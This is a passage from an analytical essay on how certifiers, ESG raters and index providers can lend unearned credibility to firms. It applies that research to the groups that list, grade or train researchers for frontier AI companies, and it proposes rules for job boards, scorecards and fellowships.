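Hiding bad news is also harder when outsiders know that the manager has the facts. If he had a 90 percent chance of learning each result, and investors expected him to hide every failure, they would value the middling firm's unmentioned activity at only about 17. The firm would then be worth 77 after reporting just the success, so it could no longer profit by always hiding failures. This is why Lyon and Maxwell see some value in encouraging firms to adopt systems that track their environmental impact. *When Do Firms Greenwash?* (Marquis and Toffel, 2012) also studies selective disclosure and describes how firms report relatively harmless impacts to create "an impression of transparency".

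Outsiders often can't tell which safety tests an AI company has run. If its report on a new model omits a test, the company may have hidden a bad result or may never have run the test. This uncertainty lets companies benefit from disclosing selectively. Selective disclosure affects rankings most, because they depend on company reports. A fellowship can contribute to the problem if a company publicizes its mentoring but not how little computing power its safety team gets.

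### Labels that attract the wrong firms

Adverse selection can make a label worse than useless. It occurs when the firms that seek a label are worse than those that don't, so a shopper who chose at random among firms *without* the label would do better than one who trusted it.

The best-known example is TRUSTe, which granted privacy seals to websites. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared about half a million popular sites, using data from the firm SiteAdvisor. Its software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail arrived, then installed any programs the site offered and checked them for spyware. Of the 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal, 5.4 percent were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5 percent of sites without it. An untrustworthy site was about 2.2 times as likely to have the seal as a trustworthy one, so seeing the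 seal should have made someone slightly more suspicious.

TRUSTe's seal was still a bad sign when Edelman considered only sites that offered downloads or asked for an email address, and when he allowed for each site's popularity. This is some evidence against the possibility that TRUSTe's members simply had more complicated sites, with more ways to fail.

Dubious sites had more to gain from TRUSTe's seal than famous sites did, and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. It relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. Between January 2003 and the time of the study, it received 3,416 complaints from users and required no member to change anything as a result. It had reportedly revoked two seals in ten years.

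The seal also seems to have gradually become less reliable. All 28 sites that had it in January 1998 were later found trustworthy, but 3.4 percent of the 1,554 sites that had it in January 2006 were not. The higher figure of 5.4 percent covers only popular sites. Edelman suggests that the first members, which were reputable, gave the seal a good name that less reputable companies could exploit until users noticed. But he could judge the early members only by their later behavior, and some may have changed by then.

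TRUSTe rejected these conclusions. Replying to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful one had to change something first. It also said that its standards concerned privacy and informed choice, which is a fair point, because a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. But if users took a privacy seal to mean that a site was safe, as Edelman believes they did, the seal gave some unpleasant sites unearned credit even when TRUSTe applied its rules correctly. Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

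BBBOnLine's rival seal had stricter checks, and only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy. With numbers that small, its advantage over other sites could be due to chance, and the advantage disappeared among sites with downloads or sign-up forms. The checks were also slow, and BBBOnLine later closed the program to new applicants. The journal version of the study, *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (2011), extends the argument to search engines, which implicitly endorse the sites whose advertisements they choose to show.

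In 1988, four years after gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, the US chemical industry's trade association adopted a program called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow environmental and safety principles, but in the early years no outsider checked whether they did, and the association did not expel those that fell short. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that firms with dirtier operations were more likely to join, and that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical firms.

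Dirtier firms might join a program because they want help to improve. The program would then be worthwhile, even though its label would reflect badly on members. Responsible Care's members improved slowly, which counts against this explanation. That doesn't prove the program made them worse, because they may have been the firms that would have found it hardest to improve anyway.

AI job boards and rankings are less exposed to adverse selection, because the people who run them choose which companies to include. Companies do decide whether to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, but in 2026 the five that answered had the five highest scores, the opposite of what happened at TRUSTe. This is weak evidence, because answering the survey improves a company's score a little. Fellowships are more exposed, since a company can choose to offer mentors or start its own program, and one with a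 bad reputation among safety researchers has more to gain by doing so.

### Who pays the rater

TRUSTe charged members up to $7,999 a year. Edelman (2006) pointed out that a certifier paid this way earns a fee for each site it approves and nothing for those it rejects. Raising its standards would protect its reputation in the long run but reduce its income right away.

Berg and colleagues note that firms pay for their own credit ratings and can shop around for a flattering agency, whereas investors pay for ESG ratings. But in 2019 the two biggest credit-rating companies bought ESG raters, with Moody's taking over Vigeo-Eiris and S&P Global taking over RobecoSAM. These ESG raters were then assessing many firms that paid their new owners for credit ratings.

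Li, Lou and Zhang (2024), in *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, used the takeovers as a natural experiment. They found that the two raters afterward gave higher ESG ratings to their owners' existing clients than to comparable firms, and that the increase was larger for clients with closer business ties. The ratings also became less informative about these clients' future ESG news, whereas they should have become more accurate if the raters had simply learned more about the clients from their new owners. The business relationship could therefore affect a client's ESG rating even if the client never paid for the rating or asked for a better one.

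Nonprofits can have conflicts of interest too. In 2008, Clorox, best known for its bleach, introduced a line of plant-based cleaning products called Green Works. The Sierra Club, one of the oldest environmental groups in the United States, let the company put the club's logo on the bottles in return for a share of the sales. Some Sierra Club members objected.

Green Works may well have been better for the environment than ordinary cleaners, and a payment doesn't prove that the Sierra Club's judgment was wrong. But shoppers couldn't easily tell whether the club would have endorsed Green Works without being paid. Because its income grew with sales, the club also had a financial reason to keep supporting the products even if it came to doubt them. And shoppers could easily have taken its endorsement of one product line as approval of Clorox, much as job-seekers may take a listing for a safety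 job at OpenAI as approval of the company.

80,000 Hours and the Future of Life Institute do not appear to charge AI companies for listings or grades, so they avoid the simplest form of this conflict. The Moody's and S&P result is more worrying for them because it suggests that less direct ties can also bias a rating. Several organizations that rank AI models or train researchers have such ties to the companies.

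## Whether being rated, or losing an endorsement, changes a company's conduct

The strongest defense of the organizations that list AI companies, grade them or train their future staff is that endorsing a company gives an organization leverage over it. Once a company values its place on a list, whoever runs the list can ask for something in return and threaten to remove the company, a threat that someone who never endorsed it can't make.

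The defense depends on companies caring enough about an endorsement to change what they do. Researchers have tested this mostly by studying the environmental records of large publicly traded firms.

### After a good or bad rating

Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, studied environmental ratings by KLD, the agency whose "concerns" predicted pollution better than its "strengths" did. Firms that KLD rated poorly later improved their environmental performance more than firms with better ratings or none. They were especially likely to improve if they could do it cheaply or were under strict regulation. Some might have improved anyway, since a firm will probably do better after an unusually bad year.

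Rated firms also seem to watch each other. Sharkey and Bromley tracked the toxic emissions of firms that KLD started rating between 2001 and 2004 and of firms it didn't rate. According to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, rated firms cut their emissions more when KLD also rated their peers.

A good rating can lead a company to do less of what earned it the rating. In the early 1990s, KLD rated large firms as generous if they gave at least 1.5 percent of their pretax profits to charity, and hoped that the others would give more to earn the rating. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) reports that the less generous firms did not respond, while the firms rated as generous cut their giving by about a quarter, from above 2 percent of profits to about 1.5 percent.

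Lewis and Carlos suspect that managers did not want investors to think they were giving away shareholders' money. But average giving ended up almost exactly at KLD's threshold, so some managers may have learned how little they needed to give. Either explanation could apply to Anthropic's managers. They have warned investors that the company's position on safety may bring a political backlash, and they can see from the AI Safety Index that Anthropic could do somewhat worse and still come first.

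### Firms threatened with removal

Researchers have also studied what firms do when they may lose their place on a list. FTSE, a British index company, runs FTSE4Good, an index of large firms that meet its standards of social responsibility. In 2002 it tightened the environmental standards. *Change for Good* (Mackenzie, Rees and Rodionova, 2011) followed 1,046 firms that fell short of the new standards. Of these, 388 were already in the index. FTSE gave them until 2005 to comply or leave, sent them reminders and often discussed the standards with them at length. The other 658 could join if they met the standards, but FTSE did not contact them.

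By 2005, 49 percent of the threatened firms had complied, compared with 23 percent of the others. If FTSE's pressure caused the whole difference, it led about 100 firms to comply.

The threatened firms had already met one set of standards to get into the index, so they may have been keener to improve even before the threat. The gap remained after Mackenzie and colleagues allowed for industry, country, environmental risk, governance and financial performance, but they could not measure keenness directly. Rodionova concluded in her later thesis, *Engaging on corporate social responsibility*, that both FTSE's conversations with firms and its threat of exclusion had helped.

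Firms met the new standards by adopting policies, management systems and public reports. FTSE did not require them to pollute less, although earlier research had linked such management systems to better environmental performance. Removal could also embarrass a firm, because FTSE announced the names of those it dropped. When it dropped Toyota in 2007 over labor rights, several Japanese newspapers reported it.

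FTSE later added a climate standard. In June 2021, 208 members fell short of it and had a year to improve. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2023), 174 did so, and FTSE removed the other 34. The result was much better than in 2005, but this time there was no comparison group, and many large firms were adopting climate policies in those years anyway.

A randomized experiment gives better evidence. A provider of climate indices had a public rule against firms without a climate target verified by an outside body, the Science Based Targets initiative. Heeb and Kölbel (2024), in *The Impact of Climate Engagement*, randomly picked 300 of the 1,227 firms without such a target, and the provider's chief executive wrote to them about the rule. After a year, 21.0 percent of the firms that were sent the letter had committed to setting a target, compared with 15.7 percent of the rest.

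The rule applied to both groups, so the experiment measured only the added effect of a letter from the chief executive. The letter led to about 16 more commitments, which are only promises to set a target. According to Altiorem's summary of the experiment, *The impact of climate engagement*, roughly 4 percent of firms in each group had a verified target after a year.

The longer-run results are more impressive. *Index Provider Engagement and Climate Action* (Kölbel and Heeb, 2024) reports that the letter raised the share of firms with a commitment or target by 6.4 percentage points within two years, and cut firms' reported carbon emissions by about 18 percent after four years. The drop in emissions is surprisingly large, because even if the extra 6.4 percent of firms had stopped emitting carbon altogether, average emissions would have fallen by only about 6 percent, unless those firms were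 unusually heavy polluters. Either the letter also influenced many firms whose public targets it did not change, or the estimate is too high.

Little money depended on how a firm responded. Heeb and Kölbel noted in a 2025 presentation that exchange-traded funds tracking these indices held only about $100 million, though some very large investors also licensed the indices. This is encouraging for AI safety nonprofits, which have no investments to withdraw.

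### Why some threats work

Heeb and Kölbel found a much smaller effect with Florian Berg in *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings*, the study in which ESG funds slowly sold their shares in firms that MSCI had downgraded. In the two years after a downgrade, firms did not get better at managing environmental or social issues. Neither upgrades nor downgrades changed how much firms invested in their businesses. Only corporate governance changed, improving after downgrades and worsening after upgrades.

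The three researchers think managers were picking "low-hanging fruit". Better governance may be the cheapest way to raise a rating, and few shareholders object to it. However, the study used MSCI's own scores to judge firms' practices, so it would have missed any improvement that MSCI missed. The researchers also cite Gantchev, Giannetti and Li, who found that firms did improve their environmental and social practices after bad press.

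One reason for the weak response may be that a firm can't tell from a downgrade what to do. MSCI may lower a firm's rating because the firm's practices have got worse, but also because competitors have improved, or because MSCI thinks the firm faces more risk or now gives an issue more weight. FTSE, by contrast, gave its members a list of requirements and a deadline, and was willing to discuss both with them.

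Much of what a downgraded firm stood to lose may also have been hard to see, because ESG funds sold its shares only gradually, whereas FTSE's members knew that they would lose their place in the index. The cost of complying matters too. Roughly speaking, a firm that thinks only of money will do what an endorser asks if:

cost of complying < chance of losing the endorsement × cost of losing it

Suppose an AI company would have to spend an extra $5 million on recruiting if a job board dropped it, and its managers think there is a 20 percent chance of that (both figures are invented). They should then be willing to spend up to $1 million to stay on the board. That would easily pay for a good whistleblowing policy, but it would cover little of what the company could lose by releasing models more cautiously. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, a delay that lost it 1 percent of a month's sales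 would cost about $57 million.

Managers don't always think this way. Mackenzie and colleagues cite earlier research in which people at FTSE4Good companies said they had not necessarily made changes for the sake of the index, but that it gave them a benchmark. Someone at OpenAI who already wants a stricter policy might likewise find it useful to show colleagues what outside experts recommend, even if nobody there fears a bad grade.

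### What AI companies did after their grades

The AI Safety Index does include specific requests. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed ways in which each company could raise its score "with relatively modest effort". OpenAI, for example, could stop its leaders from overriding its safety advisory group. But the institute grades companies with or without their consent, so it can hardly threaten to remove them, and they stand to lose only part of a grade.

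The institute also asked Anthropic to restore its commitment to pause. Anthropic could easily put the words back, but keeping the promise could cost billions of dollars. Even if the reviewers had given its safety framework an A instead of a B-, Anthropic's overall score would have risen by only about 0.2 points, just enough to turn its C+ into a B-.

Meta may have responded to its grade. It ranked sixth in December 2025 with a D. By the next edition it had published a more detailed safety framework, and it rose to fourth with a D+. But xAI, which had also received a D, updated its framework too, then did not answer the institute's survey and fell to an F.

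Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also published fuller frameworks in this period. The Future of Life Institute connects these updates with approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union, which could explain them even if the Index had no effect. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had all received a D or D- in December, and none of them had published a framework by the July edition. All five companies that updated theirs are American or American-owned, as we would expect if the law was the main cause.

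The comparison is imperfect. Chinese companies may care less about what an American nonprofit thinks of them. Mistral, which is European and new to the Index, had not published a full framework either, despite the European deadline. Law and ratings may also reinforce each other, as Chatterji and Toffel's finding about regulated firms suggests. A company that has to write a framework anyway can improve it slightly to raise its grade with almost no extra effort.

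Outside audits are another case where the timing suggests the Index may have had an effect. One of its reviewers complained in July that Anthropic had no independent audit, and in November METR published an independent report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic's framework had already promised some outside checks before the complaint, and METR's report covered only one subject, not the whole framework.

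Anthropic seems to have changed one practice affecting whistleblowers without pressure from a scorecard. *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic put secret clauses against criticizing the company into severance agreements, and backed down only after the public attacked OpenAI for doing the same. The OpenAI scandal broke in spring 2024, months before the first edition of the Index. If the allegation is right, bad press about a competitor was enough to change Anthropic's practice, though the change required little of the company.

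Over the same years, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened their pledges to pause development. The first three have the best grades in the Index, and Meta is the only company whose letter grade improved in July. The Index did not prevent the change that its reviewers most regretted, though nobody can check whether the companies would have weakened their pledges sooner or further without it. Competition is the obvious explanation for the weaker pledges, since some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their rivals do.

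Dario Amodei would probably reject the idea that Anthropic is careful only when caution costs it little money. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said in October that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away customers under Chinese control. Those decisions may have cost Anthropic a lot of money. But a company can have its own reasons for restraint, so these decisions are not evidence that outside endorsers have any leverage over it.

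### The statement of November 18, 2026

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the leaders of two organizations that had ranked it or its models first on safety signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and calls on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power". The Center for AI Safety, one of the two organizations, coordinated it.

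*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the center's three charges: that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The signatories also accuse the company of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public, which amounts to a charge of safety-washing.

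Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) cites Amodei's September statement that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all" and Anthropic's disclosure the next month, in its S-1, that Claude was writing more than 90 percent of its own code. The institute also says that Anthropic would not back a major California safety bill until legislators had removed key provisions. In July, the institute's reviewers had judged Anthropic more cooperative on regulation than OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Both judgments could be right, because a company can weaken a bill and still be more helpful than its rivals.

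The signatories have little else in common. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. Leaders of PauseAI, which wants to stop frontier development, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who wants development to go as fast as possible. Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, counted about 430 signatures by the evening of November 19, and the Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 by November 24.

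Many of these people had no approval to withdraw. Some also run AI companies, including Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead the Future of Life Institute, matter more to Anthropic's safety reputation. Four months after their institute ranked Anthropic first of nine companies, Tegmark called Anthropic "the most guilty of all". David Krueger, one of the seven experts who reviewed the companies for the Index, signed too. He was already critical in July, when he called the companies' lack of progress toward credible safety plans "scandalous".

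Unlike FTSE's warnings to its members, the statement sets no deadline and doesn't list what Anthropic could do to regain the signatories' approval. Aguirre separately demanded that Anthropic immediately stop its drive for recursive self-improvement and push for laws to make its competitors do the same, but few demands would require the company to give up more. The signatories had also already condemned Anthropic, so they could not threaten to condemn it if it refused.

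Anthropic has answered this kind of criticism by defending its record. After Jacob Coxon's resignation in September, a spokesperson said that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", as City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported. As evidence, the company cited its responsible scaling policy, which it had weakened in February. It also said it would support a lawful, verifiable way for the industry to pace its releases together. In an article Nolan published ten days later, a spokesperson said that Anthropic had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. That general defense did not answer the three charges.

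### Why the stock market can't settle it

Anthropic's shares began trading as planned on November 19, while more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Investors valued the company at about $1.76 trillion at the end of the day.

The fact that trading went ahead is almost no evidence that the statement failed, because a company that has spent months preparing to sell its shares is very unlikely to call off the sale over a statement published the day before. The share price isn't much better evidence. Researchers doing an event study would predict the price from the shares' earlier movements, but Anthropic's shares had no trading history.

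We also couldn't have detected a small effect. If the statement had lowered Anthropic's first-day value by 1 percent, investors would have lost nearly $18 billion, which is too small to distinguish from the fall of hundreds of billions over the next nine days. We can't attribute that fall to the statement either, for the same reasons.

Investors had also known about most of the charges for months, so those who cared may already have taken them into account. Some may even have liked the accusation that Anthropic was racing to build self-improving AI before anyone else, because the winner could make a great deal of money.

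The statement is more likely to influence lawmakers and researchers who are deciding where to work, but both may take months or years to act. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". If some of them turn down jobs there, the loss may not show up in the share price for a long time, if ever. It is also too early to look for changes in Anthropic's conduct. By early December the company had had just over two weeks to respond, whereas FTSE gave its members three years.

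### What an endorser gives up by leaving

The threat of removal can no longer influence a firm once it has been removed. FTSE wrote to its members about the new standards but not to other firms, so a removed firm joined the group FTSE did not contact. Only 23 percent of that group met the new standards. A removed firm may want to get back in, but nobody is talking to it about how to do so. IPE, a magazine for pension investors, places Heeb and Kölbel's experiment in a line of research that supports engaging with firms instead of selling their shares.

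Leaving could have similar drawbacks in AI. 80,000 Hours can show a harsh warning about Anthropic to people considering jobs there. If it stopped listing them, some people would find the same jobs on a less critical site, or on Anthropic's own careers page, and never see the warning. If MATS stopped accepting mentors from Anthropic, its fellows would lose some useful teachers, while the company could keep training people in its own fellowship. Anthropic might stop answering the Future of Life Institute's survey if it saw no chance of fair treatment, and the Index's reviewers would then have less evidence.

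On the other hand, an endorser that will never withdraw its endorsement has no leverage. If Anthropic's managers believe that 80,000 Hours will list their safety vacancies whatever the company does, they have no reason to do anything to keep the endorsement. 80,000 Hours may still be right to list the jobs for its stated reason, which is the good that people can do in them. But anyone who defends staying on good terms with AI companies for the sake of influence should be able to name a sacrifice that a company made as a result, and Meta's more detailed safety framework doesn't count as one.

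## Safeguards for organizations that list, rank or train

Endorsers could take many precautions against giving AI companies unearned credibility, but researchers have properly tested very few of them. The best test took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where environmental auditors had been telling the regulator that polluting plants were clean.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, many of Gujarat's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Some people in the business said a report could cost as little as $200, which was too little to pay for the measurements, so some auditors were presumably making up the numbers.

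*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the regulator on 473 plants. About half of the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random and paid a flat fee from a central fund, which was nearly twice the usual price and enough to cover the work. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings were close to the engineers' earned up to 50 percent more per audit than the least accurate ones.

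Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles in their smoke, but the engineers found that 59 percent of the plants they checked exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly reported about 29 percent of readings as legal, and the reforms cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors.

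The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. But the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, probably because the regulator rarely shut off a plant's electricity unless it was far over the limit. The size of the fall depends on a few plants in the comparison group with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

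The researchers estimated that the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and tentatively put the benefits at $7,300. In 2015 the regulator introduced random assignment across the state, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the researchers' own network.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, we can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for them at the same time. The changes probably also depend on one another. An auditor with a guaranteed fee and no fear of inspection could keep the money and invent the readings as before.

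### What an AI ranker could copy

The experts who grade companies for the AI Safety Index are volunteers, and the companies don't choose them, so they don't have the Gujarat auditors' main conflict of interest. The outside testers AI companies hire to examine their models are much more like those auditors. Companies could instead pay into a common fund that assigned the testers and paid them a fixed rate.

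That would be harder to arrange than it was in Gujarat. Only a few organizations can test a frontier model well, and they need time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. A company could also refuse to admit a tester it expected to be strict. Gujarat's plants risked closure if they submitted no audit, but about three in ten still submitted none in a typical year. Some of those plants said the requirement didn't apply to them.

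Repeat checks are much easier to copy, because a ranker can do them without anyone's permission. The latest AI Safety Index had 37 indicators for each of nine companies, or 333 entries. A second team could redo the research for a random fifth, about 67 entries, without seeing the first team's work. If a researcher had skewed five entries in a company's favor, the second team would have a 67 percent chance of checking at least one of them (1 − 0.8⁵). Gray Swan could let an outside team rerun a fifth of its tests under a confidentiality agreement, so people wouldn't have to take its private questions on trust.

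Repeat checks work only if there is a right answer to find, as when an engineer measures the smoke from a chimney again. A second panel can't establish that Anthropic's plans for superintelligence deserve a D+, since even if it gave the same grade, the two panels might just share the same assumptions. A ranker could, however, ask reviewers to predict events that anyone can later check, such as whether a company will publish the test results it has promised, and then give more weight to the reviewers who predict well.

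A nonprofit also lacks the regulator's power to punish. Accurate reports seem to have led plant owners to pollute less because the owners feared how the regulator would respond. If no lawmaker, customer or recruit acts on an accurate grade, the company has much less reason to change.

### Criteria, corrections and minimum standards

Publishing the criteria for an endorsement is meant to correct readers' wrong guesses about what a company did to earn it. This costs almost nothing, but experiments on disclaimers and labels give little reason to expect an explanation on a separate page to work, so the criteria should appear beside the company's name wherever the name appears. A directory entry could read "Safety and security jobs only. We think this company is reckless." Companies can still game published criteria by doing only what the endorser measures.

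Companies can also help catch mistakes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024), which governs ESG raters, requires them to notify a firm at least two working days before rating it for the first time, so that the firm can point out factual errors. The firm has no right to influence the method or the result. A check like this might have helped the Future of Life Institute, whose July report gave OpenAI a C in one place and a C+ in another. A company with many lawyers could use the fact-check to argue about its grade. A ranker could discourage this by sending companies the evidence without the grades and publishing every correction they request.

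Minimum standards are useful because a ranking puts some company first even if all of them are reckless. If a company must meet a certain standard to get a B, and none does, even the top company will get a lower grade. One kind of minimum caps a company's overall grade based on its lowest domain grade. Another could require a particular practice, such as a commitment to stop development under stated conditions.

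A fixed threshold can be gamed, as in Gujarat, where dishonest auditors aimed for figures just below the legal limit. Requiring a commitment could also reward hypocrisy. Anthropic, which openly gave up its promise to pause unilaterally, would fail such a requirement, while a less honest company could pass by keeping the promise on its website and ignoring it. A ranker should therefore ask who at the company has the authority to stop a training run, and whether that person has ever used it.

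Companies may also press for a lower standard. One researcher on the Fair Trade movement concluded that major companies' involvement seems to have weakened its standards and encouraged weaker rival labels. Flexible standards may be especially easy to weaken. A ranker can partly protect itself by setting its minimum standard before it knows which companies will pass.

### Expiry dates, removal and return

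In February 2026, two months after the AI Safety Index gave Anthropic a C+, the company dropped its commitment to pause. The C+ remained the index's latest grade for Anthropic until July. Expiry dates limit how long an outdated grade can help a company, and an endorser can add a notice much sooner if something important changes.

An expiry date helps only if somebody enforces it. TRUSTe told the public that it annually rechecked the websites with its privacy seal, but in 2014 it settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had often failed to do so. A mark should therefore disappear automatically unless someone renews it. Companies may still keep using an old one. French inspectors treat it as a misleading practice when a firm keeps using a label after its membership of the scheme ends, according to CosmeticOBS, a cosmetics industry news service.

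Organizations that announce in advance what would get a company removed, and what would get it reinstated, give the company a reason to act. Firms seem to respond better to specific demands and a deadline than to an unexplained downgrade. Announcing the criteria also prevents organizations from removing companies quietly.

The conditions for letting a company return are the hardest to write. Raymond Arnold, who wanted OpenAI off the 80,000 Hours job board, feared that it might announce a new safety team and do only the minimum necessary to look good. A better condition requires the company to give something up and can be confirmed by other people. For example, if OpenAI claims to have released its former staff from agreements not to criticize it, they can say whether it has.

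An endorser may also fail to enforce its conditions when a company breaks them, perhaps because the endorser's staff have friends at the company or fear losing access to it. Publishing the conditions doesn't prevent this, but it means outsiders will notice.

### Advertisements and conflicts of interest

A company that ranks first with a mediocre grade will prefer to advertise the rank rather than the grade. The European Union rules address a similar problem by requiring ESG raters that let clients publish a rating to attach a link to the method. Few people will click a link, so AI rankers should ask for more. They could let companies use the rankers' logos and charts only in advertisements that also give the overall grade, the worst domain grade and the date, all in the same type size.

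This would cost very little, but it wouldn't stop a company from writing "ranked first for safety" without the logo, because it doesn't need a license to state its rank. Journalists and job applicants will also repeat the rank in their own words.

Keeping people with conflicts of interest out of a decision is safer than the usual remedy, disclosure, because experiments have found that disclosure can make advisers more biased. Under the European Union regulation, staff can't help rate a firm if they own its shares, or if they have worked for it or done business with it in the past year in a way that could cause a conflict. If an analyst leaves to join a firm she rated, the rater must review her recent work on it. People involved in a rating must also wait nine months before taking a senior management job at the firm.

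Rules like these would bar Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, from Gray Swan's scoring of OpenAI's models. The regulation also forbids raters to sell consulting to companies. If AI rankers followed that rule, FAR.AI might have to choose between ranking developers and helping them improve their safeguards, which would be a real loss. The field is so small that banning every connection could leave nobody competent to grade. A sensible compromise would be to exclude people with shares in, or recent jobs at, the companies being graded, and to disclose older connections.

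Staff rules would also not cover some of the ties that worry critics most. Holden Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei don't work for 80,000 Hours, so restrictions on its reviewers wouldn't address the connection between its largest funder and Anthropic. The job board could at least move its disclosure of that connection from a footnote in an article to its page on Anthropic.

### A rule for a job board

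A board such as the one run by 80,000 Hours could adopt something like this:

> We list a job at a frontier AI company only if two reviewers with no financial or family ties to the company agree that the job's main work reduces catastrophic risk. We print our opinion of the company on every listing and in our directory. Listings expire after 90 days unless we review them again. We remove a team's jobs if the company breaks a public promise about the team's resources, and restore them when team members confirm that the company has kept the promise for six months. We announce every removal.

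The main drawback is the time required. In mid-November 2026, the 80,000 Hours directory showed 95 open roles at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. If two reviewers each spent half an hour on every role, instead of the minute or less that a familiar role usually gets now, the reviews would take 95 hours a quarter, or about two and a half weeks of full-time work. A company could also get around the rule by never promising its safety team anything, so the reviewers would have to ask about resources even if the company had made no promises.

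OpenAI's advertisement for a "Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety" would be a hard case. If OpenAI is going to build self-improving AI regardless, someone competent badly needs to test whether its monitoring works. But the same researcher might mostly help OpenAI get there sooner. Under the rule, the reviewers would have to agree on the job's *main* work, which is unclear from the advertisement. They should ask OpenAI how the last person on the team spent her time and whether the team can delay an experiment. If OpenAI won't answer, they should leave the job off the board, even though that might keep a good candidate from an important job.

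### A rule for a scorecard

The Future of Life Institute already does some of the following:

> We publish our criteria before we start grading. No company can get an overall grade above C unless it gets at least a C- for existential safety. A second team repeats a random fifth of our factual research. Companies can correct our facts but do not see their grades in advance. Nobody grades a company if they or their household own its shares, or if they have worked for it in the past year. Grades expire after nine months. Companies that use our logo to advertise a rank must print their overall grade, their lowest grade and the date beside it.

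Under this rule, Anthropic's C+ in the July 2026 edition would have become a C, the same as OpenAI's, because both companies got a D+ for existential safety. Anthropic could still call itself first on the unrounded score, so the ranker would have to decide whether to publish unrounded scores.

David Krueger reviewed companies for the July edition and then signed the November statement against Anthropic. If he offered to grade the company again, the specimen rule would let him, because it covers only financial and employment ties. Letting him take part seems right on balance. He may have formed his opinion by studying the evidence, as a reviewer should, and a panel that excluded everyone with a harsh opinion would be too lenient. But Anthropic could reasonably complain, and it might stop answering the institute's survey.

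The institute could publish Anthropic's grade both with and without Krueger's marks. If the letter grade stayed the same, the complaint would be much weaker. But readers could work out roughly how he had graded the company, so he would have to give up the confidentiality reviewers now have. The institute's leaders also signed the statement. They don't do the grading, but their staff gather the evidence, so having a separate team check that evidence is more important.

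### A rule for a fellowship

A program such as MATS doesn't grade companies, so its rule has to deal with money, mentors and the way it describes its alumni:

> AI companies may give to our general fund but may not pay for particular fellows or mentors. Donations from any one company and its staff may not add up to more than a tenth of our budget. Mentors tell applicants who they work for and whether they own shares in an AI company. We report how many alumni work at frontier AI companies, how many of those work on safety, and how many alumni did not reply. Companies may say that their staff mentor our fellows, but not that we have approved their safety practices.

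The limit covers gifts from staff because employees who have grown rich from their shares could otherwise replace the company as the main donor. Covering staff would be awkward to enforce, since people can give through foundations that don't name their donors. The reporting requirement is much less of a burden. It would have shown readers that a MATS alumnus on an alignment team and one on a pretraining team have very different jobs, even at the same company.

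Suppose Anthropic offers to pay for 30 extra fellows and have its own researchers mentor them. MATS turns away most of its applicants, so it could surely find 30 more good ones. The rule would still require MATS to refuse. The field might then have 30 fewer safety researchers, which is a large loss to accept in order to avoid a misleading impression.

The program could invite Anthropic to give the same money to the general fund instead, up to the limit. If the company mainly wants more people working on safety, it should find that nearly as attractive. If it declines, it probably wanted recruits or publicity, and it can get both by expanding its own fellowship. That fellowship, which would clearly not be independent, might then train those 30 people anyway.

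### What the law requires

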